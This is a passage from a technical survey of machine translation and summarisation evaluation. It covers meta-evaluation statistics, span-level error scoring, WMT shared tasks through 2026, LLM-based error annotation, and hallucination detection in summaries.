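| Metric | Pearson, all segments pooled | acc_eq | Pairwise difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
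| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| Sentinel, output only | 0.306 (10) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.262 (13) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.246 (15) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

The source-only sentinel never receives the translations, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. It still easily beats BLEU in the first column. It can learn that long or complicated sentences tend to get worse translations, and this raises a correlation pooled over all segments. Only score comparisons within a segment are relevant to which translation of a sentence is better.

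When translations are compared within segments, the source-only sentinel has the lowest acc_eq, at 0.429. It never sees the translations, so it calls every pair a tie and is right only when the humans also tied, so 42.9% of the pairs must have been human ties. BLEU did hardly better, at 0.431.

The output-only sentinel's result is the most troubling. It scores translations without access to the source, so it cannot detect that output A, "The authority rejected the application", reverses the authority's decision. Yet it ranked sixth under acc_eq, ahead of COMET-22. Part of its success may be legitimate, since clumsy wording often accompanies mistranslation. But if this sentinel can do well in a test, doing well in that test is little evidence that a metric checks meaning. Perrella and colleagues suspected that leading metrics also rely on such spurious correlations in their training data,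 and found that WMT's tests favoured metrics trained to imitate human scores.

Dilanni and Deutsch's own statistic, in the last column, is Pearson's correlation applied to differences. For every two translations of the same segment, it takes the difference between their metric scores and the difference between their human scores. It then pools these differences over all segments and correlates them:

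PDP = Pearson correlation of (m₁ − m₂) with (h₁ − h₂), over all pairs of translations of the same segment

Under this statistic, the output-only sentinel drops to 16th place. To explain the change, the researchers used the human annotations to build a perfect detector for each MQM error category, then tested the detectors as metrics. The detectors' acc_eq scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with how common their errors were and 0.30 with how heavily each error counted. Under the new statistic, the correlations were 0.40 with frequency and 0.74 with weight. Many small style flaws can therefore outweigh a few reversals of meaning under acc_eq, which helps a metric that responds to style.

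A fresh round of human annotation should rank near the top in any fair test of metrics. On WMT's 2023 English-to-German data, two extra rounds ranked first and second under the new statistic, but fifth and eighth under acc_eq. However, as with earlier uses of Pearson correlation, a single extreme score can distort the result, so the data needs checking for outliers, much as Mathur and colleagues recommended in 2020.

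### Which systems take part

Even a good statistic depends on the systems that happen to be in the test. Consider four systems with the following average penalties, where lower is better:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A metric must rank each pair of systems in the same order as the totals do. A metric that measures only meaning gets all six pairs right, and one that measures only fluency gets none. Swapping the meaning and fluency columns leaves the totals the same but reverses these results, because the test favors metrics that measure whichever quality varies more among the systems. The metrics themselves and the weight human raters give each kind of error are unchanged.

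In 2025 Flamich and colleagues showed that optimising a translation system for either adequacy or fluency eventually reduces the other. The most natural English sentences are ones that English speakers often write, and an unusual source sentence may have no accurate translation among them. A poor system can improve in both respects at once, so the tradeoff matters most among strong systems.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, measured how often adequacy and fluency conflict in WMT's tests. They split the experts' MQM penalties into those for adequacy and those for fluency, ranked the systems by each, and compared both rankings with a ranking based on all penalties.

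| Test | Pairs that adequacy and fluency order differently | Variance of adequacy | Variance of fluency | Adequacy's pairwise accuracy | Fluency's pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2023 | 26% | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 33% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| English to German, 2024 | 28% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 29% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
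| Japanese to Chinese, 2024 | 26% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The adequacy and fluency rankings disagreed on between a quarter and a third of the pairs, so no metric with a single score could match both. Adequacy varied more than fluency in every test, so WMT favoured metrics that gave more weight to adequacy. In the Japanese test, a metric that measured only adequacy could have ranked every pair correctly.

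Some of this imbalance reflects what raters believe. Experts label many more accuracy errors than fluency errors as major, and most evaluators would want to keep that preference. The rest comes from which systems entered the competition. To isolate this part, Shayegh and colleagues calculated an F-statistic for each quality:

F = (variation between the systems' averages) / (variation among the segments of each system)

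If raters penalized every adequacy error five times as heavily, the numerator and denominator of F would grow by the same factor, so F would not change. A high F therefore reflects differences between the systems. F averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems contributed to WMT's preference.

As a remedy, the researchers in 2025 added artificial systems built to differ in a chosen quality. Adding systems that differed in fluency raised the F-statistic for fluency to 75.5 and lowered the F-statistic for adequacy to 21.7. The average agreement between the adequacy and overall rankings fell from 0.96 to 0.80.

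A year later, Shayegh himself rejected this approach. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that the artificial systems are unlike real ones and distort the test. They also dispute the idea that an uneven pool is necessarily biased. If real translation systems differ mostly in adequacy, a test should reflect that, and nobody knows how the full population of systems is distributed. They propose that evaluators choose the balance openly, using a parameter β:

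β = (variance of adequacy) / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

A value of 1 means that only adequacy varies, and 0 means that only fluency does. The variances in the table above give values from about 0.69 (English to German and English to Spanish, 2024) to 0.88 (Chinese to English). The tests therefore differed noticeably, and a metric's rank could change from one test to another even if the metric stayed the same.

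To reach a chosen β, the method gives each real system k a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. Among all the weightings that produce the right β, it picks the one with the smallest Σ wₖ², which is the closest to treating every system equally. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

weighted soft accuracy = 1 − Σ wₖwₗ |p_human − p_metric| / Σ wₖwₗ, summed over all pairs of systems k and l

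Shayegh and Kazemi tested the method by adding known amounts of adequacy or fluency information to real metrics' scores. Reweighting shifted the test's balance between adequacy and fluency as intended, while preserving its agreement with the human ratings. It did this better than the artificial systems had.

Reweighting can't add variety that the pool of systems lacks. In the four-system example, β is 0.99 for the whole group and for every pair within it, so no set of weights can change it. The method needs at least some systems that differ mainly in the other quality. Where it works, the choice of β depends on the user, and someone who wants faithful official letters would set it high. WMT's tests already favor faithfulness, partly because raters treat accuracy errors as more serious and partly because of which systems entered.

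### Scoring the errors that a program marks

Some metrics mark error spans, and evaluators have to compare those marks with an expert's. From 2023 to 2025, WMT calculated F1 from precision (P) and recall (R), both measured in characters:

P = (characters that both marked) / (characters that the program marked)

R = (characters that both marked) / (characters that the expert marked)

*The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) used a similar word-based measure of precision. It counted only the expert's major errors when measuring recall, because missing one of those does the most harm.

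Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) object in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that counting characters gives long errors more weight than short ones. Suppose an expert marks an awkward clause of 40 characters and a wrong year of four characters. A program that finds only the clause has an F1 of 0.95, and one that finds only the year has an F1 of 0.17. In MQM, an error's penalty depends on its severity, not its length, and the wrong year is probably the more severe error.

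Error-free text causes a different problem. When the expert marks nothing, calculating recall would require dividing by zero. The usual convention gives a program an F1 of 1 if it also marks nothing, and 0 if it marks anything. Evaluators who calculate F1 for each segment and then average the scores therefore reward programs for marking nothing. For example, suppose three of ten segments have one error each and the other seven have none. A program that never marks anything scores 0.7. A program that finds all three errors exactly, but raises one false alarm in each of four clean segments, scores only 0.6. Pooling the marks from all ten segments before calculating F1 fixes this, because the program that marks nothing then has a recall and an F1 of 0, while the other still scores 0.6.

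Perrella and colleagues confirmed the effect with a new kind of sentinel, which they made by randomly deleting some of the errors that four language models had marked. As they deleted more errors, segment averages rose and pooled scores fell. The effect can be large because between 19% and 77% of the translations in the MQM test sets they examined have no marked errors. On WMT's 2025 MQM data, one program with a recall of about 6% ranked first of 13 by segment averages and last by pooled scores.

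Another experiment lengthened every error mark by a few characters on each side, which raised scores under a popular measure that counts any overlap as a full match. Requiring an exact match was too strict, because a small change in length reduced scores almost to zero, even though experts often disagree about where an error begins.

Their own measure is called match with partial overlap and partial credit, or MPP. It works in three steps:

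1. Pair each predicted span with at most one expert span that it overlaps, choosing the pairs that give the highest final F1.
2. For each pair, calculate the shared characters as a fraction of the predicted span (its precision) and as a fraction of the expert span (its recall).
3. Add up the precisions and divide by the number of predicted spans, add up the recalls and divide by the number of expert spans, and combine the two results into F1. Unmatched spans count as 0.

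In the example of the clause and the year, finding either one now gives the same F1 of 0.67. For output A, if the expert marked only "rejected", the measures compare as follows:

| What the program marks | Exact match | Any overlap | Characters | MPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rejected" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole sentence | 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Each letter of "rejected" as a separate error | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.13 |

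The last row shows why the pairing is one-to-one. A program that reports eight errors where there is one would ruin any MQM score based on its marks, but a character count wouldn't show the extra errors.

WMT26 (2026) adopted MPP, with pooled marks, as its main measure for error detection. The organisers also weighted errors by severity and gave a matched pair less credit if its two severity labels differed. The change of measure can affect how much developers gain from adjusting their programs. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes an error detector for Arabic dialects, reports that widening the marked spans raised the detector's score by 0.0090 under a measure based partly on character overlap, but by only 0.0019 under MPP.

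*Beyond Prompts* keeps the any-overlap measure, which doesn't penalise loose boundaries, as its main one because it aims to find out whether a program and an expert found the same error. That is reasonable for a program that doesn't inflate its marks. Someone who highlights all of output A has noticed the reversal but scores 0.34 under MPP. The one-to-one rule is also a choice, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge, since two people can reasonably record the same problem as one long error or two short ones.

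When Perrella and colleagues used MPP to compare separate expert annotations of the same translations, F1 was between 0.28 and 0.44. The experts still did better than language models in most comparisons, whereas earlier tests based on overall scores had found that metrics matched or beat human raters. The results may differ because mistakes can cancel out in a score. If a program overlooks the reversal in output A but wrongly marks "authority" as a major error, it gives the sentence the same 5 penalty points as a correct annotation would, and the mistakes show up only when the marks themselves are compared.

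Omissions don't fit any of these measures well, because missing content has no characters in the output to mark. WMT26 has a separate field for them, where a program reports whether the whole segment has a minor omission, a major omission or none. The field doesn't record what is missing or how many omissions there are.

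## Language models that mark translation errors, 2023 to 2026

A metric such as COMET can give a translation a bad score without showing what is wrong with it. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get more detail by having language models annotate translations the way MQM experts do, marking each error and grading its severity. They either prompt a general-purpose model or train a model on experts' annotations.

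### Prompting a model to annotate

GEMBA-MQM, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, gives GPT-4 short MQM instructions and a few annotated translations as examples. It needs no reference, and the instructions and examples are the same for every language pair. AutoMQM, a Google method from *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), works in a similar way. In outline, a prompt of this kind for output A contains:

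- Task: find the errors in this translation from German into English.
- Categories: accuracy (mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text), fluency, terminology, style and locale convention.
- Severities: major if the error changes or confuses the meaning, minor if it doesn't.
- Examples: other translations with their errors correctly marked.
- Source: "Die Behörde hat den Antrag nicht abgelehnt."
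- Translation: "The authority rejected the application."
- Output format: for each error, the exact words, the category and the severity.

A correct output has a single entry, which marks "rejected" as a major mistranslation. An ordinary program then calculates a score from the list using the usual MQM weights.

Other prompts follow ESA. Almaghout and colleagues adapted theirs from the ESA guidelines. With this prompt, the model must also give an overall score from 0 to 100 and the positions of each error's first and last characters. It must enter "missing" for errors that have no location in the output, and treat additional text, such as "Here is the translation", as a major error.

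To locate each error, Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, search the translation for the words the model quotes, rather than relying on it for character positions. But the quoted words may occur more than once. Juraska and colleagues found this for 21% of the errors in WMT's 2024 English-to-German data, mostly punctuation and short, common words. Their error detector, GemSpanEval, therefore adds neighbouring words to the quotation until it matches only one place.

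### Training on experts' marks

Juraska's team made GemSpanEval by training Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the error marks from WMT's MQM data. Like a prompted model, it writes out a list of errors. XCOMET, also trained on MQM annotations, instead predicts a severity for each token of the translation and a score for the whole segment.

Training gave little advantage. On WMT's 2024 data, the average character-level F1 (overlap with the expert's marks, out of 100) was 20.5 for the largest XCOMET model and 20.3 for GemSpanEval. For Japanese to Chinese, the ordinary Gemma 3 model scored highest with only a prompt, at 28.4, compared with about 25 for each of the trained models. Juraska and colleagues think this is probably because raters' habits vary widely between years and languages. A model that has learned one group's habits may then be worse at predicting another's.

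### Checking an error by correcting it

Prompted models also mark things that aren't errors. MQM-APE, a method that Lu and colleagues published in 2025, tests each mark by trying to correct it:

1. A language model marks the errors.
2. The model edits the translation to remove each one.
3. It compares the edited translation with the original, and keeps the mark only if the edit made the translation better.

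If the model marks "rejected" in output A, the edit changes it to "did not reject", which matches the German, so the mark stays. If the model also marks "authority" and changes it to "agency", the translation doesn't improve, so the mark is removed. This check can remove false alarms, but it can't find errors that the first step missed. A model that misread "nicht" when marking errors may also misread it when comparing the two versions. The method also needs several model calls for each segment.

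### The 2025 evaluation task

WMT tests these programs against human annotations every year. The 2025 test had three tasks: scoring a translation, marking its errors and correcting it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an Italian sentence that means "We don't speak Italian" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The test covered 16 language pairs, with texts chosen to be hard to translate.

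In scoring, large language models were the best at ranking translation systems, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top places on single segments. These three metrics compare the output with a reference and were not trained on human quality scores. They beat both the language models and the trained metrics that had led in recent years. The organisers called this surprising and said it needed further analysis.

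One possible reason is that a language model's scores for single segments are noisy, and the noise averages out over a whole system. A professional reference may also help most with difficult texts and less common languages, and the 2025 test had more of these than usual. The segment-level result is weak evidence that counting matching characters is a better way to check meaning, because it depends on acc_eq, a statistic under which a metric that never saw the source had ranked sixth the year before.

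Programs still marked errors poorly. Their performance varied widely between languages and fell far short of human annotators'. In the correction task, programs could improve translations but often not with small edits. Separate challenge sets showed that automatic evaluators could still rate fluent text highly even when it was unrelated to the source.

### The 2026 evaluation task

WMT26 (2026) replaced the correction task with the more practical task of predicting whether a segment can be published without anyone checking it. The correct answers for all three tasks came from contrastive ESA, and the test covered 21 language pairs.

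| Task | What the program provides | Main measure | Planned baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error spans | Position and severity of each error | MPP, weighted by severity | XCOMET, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Scores | A quality score for each segment | Correlation with human scores | The same four language models, COMET-22, BERTScore, YiSi-1, BLEU, spBLEU, chrF |
| Error-free segments | Yes or no, without using a reference | Matthews correlation | COMET-QE, Bicleaner, a program that always answers no |

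A segment counts as error-free if the annotator marked nothing and gave it at least 85 out of 100. Such segments may be rare, and then a program can be right most of the time by always answering no. WMT26 therefore uses the Matthews correlation, which takes all four possible outcomes into account. With TP for error-free segments that the program correctly accepts, TN for faulty ones it correctly rejects, FP for faulty ones it accepts and FN for error-free ones it rejects:

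MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

Suppose that 10 of 100 segments are error-free. A program that labels 12 segments error-free, six of them correctly, is right about 90 of the 100. A program that labels no segments error-free is also right about 90, but its Matthews correlation is 0 by convention, compared with 0.49 for the first program.

The organisers also converted each team's error marks into scores, unless the team opted out. WMT deducts 10 points from 100 for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, so output A scores 90 and output B, with its two minor errors, scores 95. But a translation gets 0 if the program marks all of it as one major error. Output A therefore gets 90 from a program that highlights only "rejected" and 0 from one that highlights the whole sentence, although both detected the same reversal.

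The organisers presented their results in October 2026. Machine Translate lists their paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which states the main finding. *CompactQE*, a separate study by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), agrees. It prompted openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and each model produced a score, MQM error marks, suggested corrections and a fully edited translation in one pass. The scores matched human rankings of translation systems better than traditional neural metrics did, and nearly as well as much larger commercial models did. Companies can run such models on their own computers, which matters if the texts are confidential.

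The 2026 results are not directly comparable with those of 2025. Most of the references were now machine translations that had been edited or automatically selected, which could put reference-based metrics at a disadvantage.

### A test against three experts

The low scores for error marking could mean that the programs are bad or that the human annotations are incomplete. *Beyond Prompts*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the Russian technology company Yandex, helps to distinguish between these explanations. The team took 300 English segments from WMT's 2024 and 2025 tests, with two Russian translations of each. Three professional linguists from a pool of 35 independently annotated each translation using RATE, the slow and detailed method described earlier. Two of the three annotations served as the standard. The team scored the third against each of them and averaged the results,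 then scored other annotators and programs the same way.

A mark counted as correct if it overlapped an expert's mark by at least one character, with each mark paired at most once. All the figures are percentages.

| Annotator | Experts' errors found | Marks that matched | F1 | Experts' major errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 65.3 |
| Assessors without translation training | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
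| WMT's own annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| Yandex's prompt with GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| Fusion of three models | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

In the last row, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each annotated the translation, and Claude merged their three lists. A majority vote would not have worked well, because the models often mark the same error with different boundaries or severities.

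The fusion's F1 of 52.1 means that its marks resembled one expert's marks more closely than another expert's did, which doesn't show that it is better than an expert. It scored higher mainly because it found more of the errors without losing precision. About half of its marks and about half of the third expert's had no match, so many of the unmatched marks may be real errors or matters of taste.

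The lead also depends on how the team counted matches. The models tend to mark longer stretches of text than the experts do. Under MPP, which gives only partial credit when boundaries differ, the experts' F1 falls to about 40, while Yandex's prompt gets 39.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.8 with Claude. When GPT-5.4 decided whether two marks described the same error, the experts scored 53.1 and the fusion scored 56.4, but GPT-5.4 was also one of the three models in the fusion.

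The team chose its prompt, examples and combination of models using the same 600 translations on which it reports these results, so they probably overstate how well the final design works. The fusion also did not beat the experts at every task. It correctly picked which of two translations had the better MQM score 69.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the third expert.

For faithfulness, the column for major errors is more informative than F1, because more than half of the errors the experts marked were fluency errors and fewer than a quarter were mistranslations. Omissions were so rare, at about one per hundred segments, that the study provides almost no evidence on whether models can detect them. Models and human experts can also find a major error without recognising that it is major. If marks count only when rated at or above the middle of RATE's five severity levels, GPT-5.4's detection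 rate falls from 74.7% to 61.3%, and the third expert's falls from 65.3% to 54.0%.

### Better models, incomplete labels

The most striking result in the table is that WMT's annotators, who worked much faster than the experts, marked only 12.3% of the errors that an expert marked. Most of what they did mark was right. In an earlier comparison by Popov and colleagues, even XCOMET and a GPT-4o version of GEMBA-MQM found more of the errors that experts marked (33% to 44%) than WMT's annotators did (21%).

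The Yandex team then applied its method unchanged to five other language pairs. This is a fairer test, because the team hadn't used their data to design the method. The table compares the fusion with a second human annotator.

| Language pair and labels | Second annotator's F1 | GEMBA-MQM's F1 | Fusion's F1 | Marked errors the fusion found | Fusion's marks that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
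| English to German, MQM | 35.7 | 32.5 | 39.7 | 45.2 | 35.5 |
| Chinese to English, MQM | 42.9 | 35.2 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 48.4 |
| Czech to German, ESA | 27.2 | 19.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 22.9 |
| English to Italian, ESA | 22.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 70.1 | 10.5 |
| English to Chinese, ESA | 16.7 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 64.5 | 9.2 |

On MQM data, where experts had marked more errors, the fusion again agreed with the annotators better than a second human did. On the sparser ESA data, the results were mixed. The fusion found 70% of the errors marked in Italian, but nine out of ten of its marks didn't match any of those errors. The Russian results suggest that many of these unmatched marks were real errors, but no experts checked the Italian ones. For English to Chinese, GEMBA-MQM scored higher than the fusion although it found only half as many of the marked errors, so a developer who relied on those labels would choose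 the program that misses more.

The practical case for these models is strong even if they only equal an expert. The team estimates that annotating 10,000 segments costs about $48,920 with one expert, $1,720 with the fusion and between $20 and $385 with a single model. In a preliminary trial, experts who saw the fusion's report after finishing their own work increased their marks from 5.6 to 7.0 per segment. As in earlier experiments on suggestions, some of the extra marks may reflect deference to the program.

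### How much depends on the prompt

How well a model marks translation errors depends on its instructions. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 27.0 with GEMBA-MQM's prompt and 39.3 with detailed RATE instructions that included short examples of each category. Without the examples, F1 was lower with the detailed instructions (31.2) than with a brief version (34.2).

Full demonstrations mattered more, provided they were good. Examples taken from WMT's ESA annotations lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, perhaps because errors left unmarked in them taught the model to overlook errors. Two examples that several experts had annotated together, chosen to cover most categories and severities, raised F1 to 44.8. Using more than two made little difference. These Russian examples worked at least as well for German and English translations as examples in those languages.

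A prompt that works well with one model can work poorly with another. With the Yandex prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per segment, more than twice as many as an expert, and only 17% of them matched the expert's. A figure for "GPT as a judge" or "a language model as a judge" therefore means little unless it comes with the model's version and the prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether to check for different kinds of errors separately. Kim and colleagues use three prompts: one for accuracy against the source, one for fluency without the source, and one for consistent names and terms across the document. This separation resembles Carroll's reasoning for using two scales. The Yandex team found little benefit in separating errors of meaning from other errors, though its fluency check included the source.

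### Judges with preferences

A model may favour translations from its own family because of their wording, or because it makes the same mistakes and so fails to detect them. A model that misreads a German idiom when translating may well misread it again when judging. *Beyond Prompts* doesn't establish how serious this problem is. GPT, Claude and Gemini models produced 221 of its 600 translations, but the paper doesn't report whether each judge was more lenient towards translations from its own family. Merging models from three companies worked slightly better than merging three runs of one model (52.1 against 50.8), as one would expect if runs of the same model miss some of the same errors.

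Kim and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a different preference. It ranked human post-editing of machine translation first or second in every language pair that included it, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the edited versions may be more polished, or that the judge may penalise translators who depart from the source's structure. The human scores that WMT later released support the second explanation, because translation from scratch had the highest average there, though the two averages cover different sets of languages and the comparison is rough. If so, the judge shares a preference with the less expert human raters who ranked the freest human translation last in 2020.

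### Languages with little data

In the same ranking, the judge placed GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, first for Ladin, a language spoken in the Italian Alps. The model's average rank across all 21 language pairs was only 18. The human translation into Ladin came 15th. The judge is also an OpenAI model, so it may have favored a related model, but it may also be that it handles Ladin too poorly to tell good translations from bad.

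Developers have few ways to test a judge in a language without annotated translations. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built a judge that gives scores without listing errors, and wanted to test it on Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They had no annotated translations, so they took 2,000 segments and damaged half with punctuation errors, missing words, random Sámi words and pieces of untranslated source text. Commercial models seemed to do better on this test than a smaller model built for Norwegian, but Garland and Berger warned that the test was artificial and that the prompt had been designed for the commercial models. They entered two versions of their judge at WMT in 2026 because they could not tell in advance which would work better. One version used a newer model for Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian.

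Training a specialised detector is no easier. *Beyond Prompts* did not test any language with little data, and the error detector for Arabic dialects in *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) had only about 1,100 sentences to train on. Random damage of the kind used for Sámi tends to leave visible traces, so a judge that detects it could still miss a fluent translation that says the opposite of its source.

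## Grounded summaries and answers, 2020 to 2026

Language models also summarise documents and answer questions about them. As in translation, the model has to keep to a supplied text, so a reader can check its output for anything added or distorted. An output is grounded if the supplied text supports everything in it.

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave things out. Suppose a letter reads, "The authority did not reject Ms Weber's application. It asked her to send proof of her address by 3 May." Here are four possible summaries:

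- "The authority wants proof of Ms Weber's address by 3 May." This is faithful, although it drops a whole sentence.
- "The authority rejected Ms Weber's application." This reverses the decision, as output A did.
- "The authority in Bonn wants proof of Ms Weber's address by 3 May." The authority may well be in Bonn, but nothing in the letter supports that.
- "Ms Weber has applied to the authority." This is grounded, but no help to someone who has to meet the deadline.

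The first and the last would both have serious omissions if judged as translations, but only the last fails as a summary. To see why, an evaluator has to know what matters to the reader. Researchers have mostly set that judgment aside and looked for distortions and additions instead.

### True additions and false ones

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used 500 BBC news articles from a collection called XSum, which pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Annotators read the journalists' summaries and those of four neural systems, and marked every stretch that the article did not support. The researchers called any such stretch a hallucination, even a single word, so the term is much broader here than in translation research. They distinguished two kinds:

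- Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the article. One system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article had him as a likely candidate.
- Extrinsic hallucinations bring in material from elsewhere. Another system renamed the candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of those written by journalists. The journalists' figure is high largely because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Systems trained on these pairs learn to add details too, but without a journalist's knowledge of the story. Intrinsic hallucinations distinguish the systems from the journalists better, appearing in 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries and 7% of the journalists'.

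Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' unsupported summaries were true. For the best system, all three annotators accepted only about one in ten. (A summary on which they disagreed did not count as true, so the real share may be a little higher.)

Maynez and colleagues concluded that a hallucination is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, took a stricter view. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt. If a model says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the supplied data doesn't mention cards, their annotators mark a hallucination even if the restaurant does take them. They reasoned that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. But they added an extra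 label to additions that might be true, so that others could exclude them. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) had already used separate labels for true and false additions of names and other entities.

It seems right to separate whether the source supports a claim from whether the claim is true. Anyone with the letter can see that it doesn't support "in Bonn", but checking whether the authority is in Bonn takes another source. MQM's accuracy category covers only the first question.

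### Error types and MQM

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors more finely. They illustrated their seven types with a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019, five years after an outbreak:

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | The regulator rejected the vaccine |
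| Entity | The regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They" appears with nobody for it to refer to |
| Discourse link | Trials come before sequencing the virus's DNA, instead of after |
| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning |

Niu and colleagues sorted errors into four types by whether they conflicted with the supplied text or were baseless, and whether they were evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, a passage recommended weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, but the answer gave weeks 20 to 32. The split between evident and subtle resembles MQM's major and minor severities, but it depends largely on how easy the problem is to verify, so a subtle conflict could do more harm than an evident one.

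The three schemes correspond to MQM's accuracy errors roughly as follows:

| MQM accuracy error | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Intrinsic hallucination | Relation, entity, circumstance, coreference, discourse link | Evident or subtle conflict |
| Addition | Extrinsic hallucination | Out of article | Evident or subtle baseless information |
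| Omission | None | None | None |

(Untranslated text has no counterpart when the source and the output are in the same language, and MQM would put garbled grammar under fluency.)

The categories in each row don't match exactly. If a summary says "Nigel" where the article says "Zac", Maynez and colleagues count it as an extrinsic hallucination because the name comes from outside the article. An MQM annotator would call it a mistranslation, and Niu and colleagues list wrong names among the evident conflicts. A count of "additions" under one scheme therefore can't be reused under another.

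Annotators agreed fairly well on whether there was an error, but less well on the type of error. In FRANK, the three crowd workers who judged each sentence had a kappa of 0.58 for whether it contained an error and 0.39 for the type. Their majority verdict nearly always matched an expert's (a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences). Maynez and colleagues' trained annotators had a kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 on single words. For RAGTruth, pairs of annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans, though these percentages include agreement by chance. Annotators in the first MQM study of machine translation had a lower word-by-word kappa of 0.30, but they worked across two languages, also had to find faults of style and grammar, and had many more categories to choose from.

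### One detector design for both tasks

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, applied the same design of detector to translations and summaries. It labels each output word as supported by the source or hallucinated. Since they had few human labels to train on, they made artificial ones:

1. Take a correct translation or summary and remove some of its words.
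2. Have BART, a network trained to restore damaged text, fill the gaps without seeing the source. If "did not reject" is missing from the sentence about the authority, BART might write "approved".
3. Compare the result with the original and label the changed words as hallucinated.
4. Train a pre-trained network to predict these labels. It uses XLM-RoBERTa for translations and its English-only relative RoBERTa for summaries.

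Zhou and colleagues count a lost negation as a hallucination, such as "this is a book" for "this is not a book". Output A would therefore contain an intrinsic hallucination under their definition, but not under HalOmi's rules. Zhou and colleagues excluded other omissions because their detector can label only words that are present in the output.

They tested the detector on Chinese-to-English translations of patents and COVID-19 texts, and on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The last column below is the F1 of a program that marks every word as hallucinated, which is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of hallucinated words.

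| Output | Hallucinated words | Detector's F1 | F1 from marking every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, standard network | 18% | 66 | 31 |
| Translations, pre-trained network | 11% | 42 | 20 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 46% | 64 | 63 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 53% | 66 | 69 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 47% | 62 | 64 |
| Summaries, BertS2S | 38% | 55 | 55 |

The detector's F1 scores look similar for translations and summaries, but only on translations did it beat the baseline of marking every word as hallucinated, scoring about twice as high. That baseline was much harder to beat on summaries because nearly half the words were hallucinated. The detector had still learned something about summaries, since it matched the baseline while marking only about half of the words, but F1 doesn't measure how much. Comparing detectors across tasks requires knowing how common errors are in each.

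### Entailment and question answering

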